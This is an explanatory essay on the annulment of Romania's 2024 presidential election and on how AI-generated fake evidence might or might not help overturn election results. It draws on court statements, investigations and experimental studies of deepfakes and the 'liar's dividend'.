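The court had ruled out a false count four days before it annulled the election. Romania's election systems had also withstood about 85,000 cyberattacks, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons for the annulment. Social media platforms had given one candidate preferential treatment, and his supporters' material lacked the labels that the law requires on political advertising. He had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence reports. The court also cited the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, but it didn't estimate how many votes any of this had changed.

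The IFES's *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment* describes the ruling as a shift, because courts had usually annulled elections over fraud or clear procedural errors. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) describes the decision as extreme and deeply concerning in a democracy. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, defends it in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), citing violations of voters' and candidates' rights and blatant disregard of the campaign finance rules.

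Later investigations have supported the claims about hidden money better than the claim that Russia directed the campaign. In December 2024 the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party said it had not paid to promote him. Romania's prosecutor general did blame a Russian campaign in September 2025, but that is an allegation rather than a finding. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, said in November 2026 that the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*).

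The dispute over Romania's annulled election has continued for two years. In July 2026, prosecutors opened a criminal case about the annulment itself after receiving 600 complaints (Marin (2026), *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). In November, the nationalist party AUR published a report on the annulment, and the presidency replied that the report added no new legal arguments (Rachieru (2026), *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). The European Commission was due to finish its own inquiry, which covers the roles of TikTok and Facebook, by the end of the year (Draghici (2026), *Documente secrete despre alegerile anulate din România, trimise la Bruxelles*).

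Language models seem to have played a small part, if any. The court didn't explain who had used AI or for what. The declassified documents described about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts and a single account that had paid TikTok users $381,000. A model could have written some comments, but paid influencers and a favourable algorithm would have worked without one.

Rightly or wrongly, nine judges set aside more than nine million votes. Any foreign state that wanted Romanians to distrust their elections got much of what it wanted, even though Georgescu did not become president. The ruling also gives a losing side a new reason to make its opponent's campaign look foreign or fake, because a court may annul the vote over suspected interference. A court can guard against this by demanding public evidence that the interference was large enough to matter, but gathering such evidence can take months,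 and the Romanian court had two days.

### From doubt to a discarded result

Many warnings about AI and elections assume that fake evidence of fraud could lead to the overturning of a valid result. Spelled out, this argument needs four premises:

1. False evidence of fraud reaches many people.
2. Enough of the losing side's supporters believe it.
3. Officials who want a different result use that belief as a pretext.
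4. The institutions that could stop them give way.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of overturning the result is the product of the chances at each step. With invented chances of 90, 50, 20 and 5 percent, the total would be 0.45 percent. Making the spread of false evidence certain would raise the total only to 0.5 percent, whereas doubling the chance that institutions give way would raise it to 0.9 percent. In real cases too, the first step, spreading false evidence, is probably the one whose chance can rise least. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), the monitoring company NewsGuard had found 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, which had appeared 432 times across 12 platforms. NewsGuard did not say that AI had produced all of them.

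Models mainly affect the first premise, by making false evidence easier to produce and more realistic. Their effect on the second could go either way, since the chatbots that help people make fakes also debunk old conspiracy theories when asked. On the third, a model can draft the legal memo but can't make an official want to use it. Models have little effect on the fourth. Attempts to overturn the 2020 US result got as far as the third premise and failed at the fourth, because judges and officials refused to cooperate.

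The arithmetic could understate the risk if officials believe a fake. A county board member who sees a convincing video of ballot stuffing at a local drop box may refuse to certify in good faith, without needing a pretext or a crowd. An image generator could produce fake local evidence for every county in the country, which national conspiracy theories can't easily supply. Certification deadlines are short, so investigators might not have time to disprove it. In most places, though, other board members, the state or a court can overrule someone who refuses to certify.

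### What false claims achieved without AI

Sceptics reply that politicians and crude fakes were already making people doubt elections. Polls after the 2020 election found that most Republicans thought Biden hadn't won legitimately, and AI had almost nothing to do with that belief. Trump repeatedly told them so, and his allies supported the claim with misdescribed footage and lawsuits. According to PolitiFact, AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, one of which was that immigrants were eating pets.

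Foreign operations have also managed without AI. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Somebody seems to have staged the scene and filmed it. Local officials identified the video as a fake the same day, and US intelligence agencies attributed it to Russia.

This reply is convincing for national elections in which a party leader promotes the false claim. A forged memo adds very little when the president is already telling his supporters that the election was stolen. Norden told Hendrix that the current administration repeats many falsehoods about elections, which is also a problem for chatbots because they rely on government sources. The reply is weaker for a local race or a country where no prominent politician is making the claim. Someone there would need evidence that convinces people without a leader's endorsement,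 so cheap, realistic fakes are more useful.

### Do AI fakes lower trust?

Even fakes that nobody believes can do damage by making people doubt what is real. In a survey that Bode and Groome describe, election officials said this was one of their main concerns about AI, because they regard public trust as their most valuable asset.

Experiments give the concern some support. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed versions of a fake video of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in the UK. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. In a later American study with about 5,750 participants, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that fake videos of a political scandal were no more convincing than the same false story in text or audio. Both studies used fakes that are crude by today's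 standards, and neither tested whether fakes make people reject an election result.

A politician can also dismiss a real recording or photograph as a fake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video.

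Video may lose that advantage as more people learn how easily AI can fake it. That would matter because recordings are among the best evidence against people who pressure election officials. Trump didn't deny that the voice was his in the recording of his call to Brad Raffensperger about Georgia's result. The next politician to make such a call could claim that AI produced the recording, and the public would have to rely on the other people on the call to confirm what they heard.
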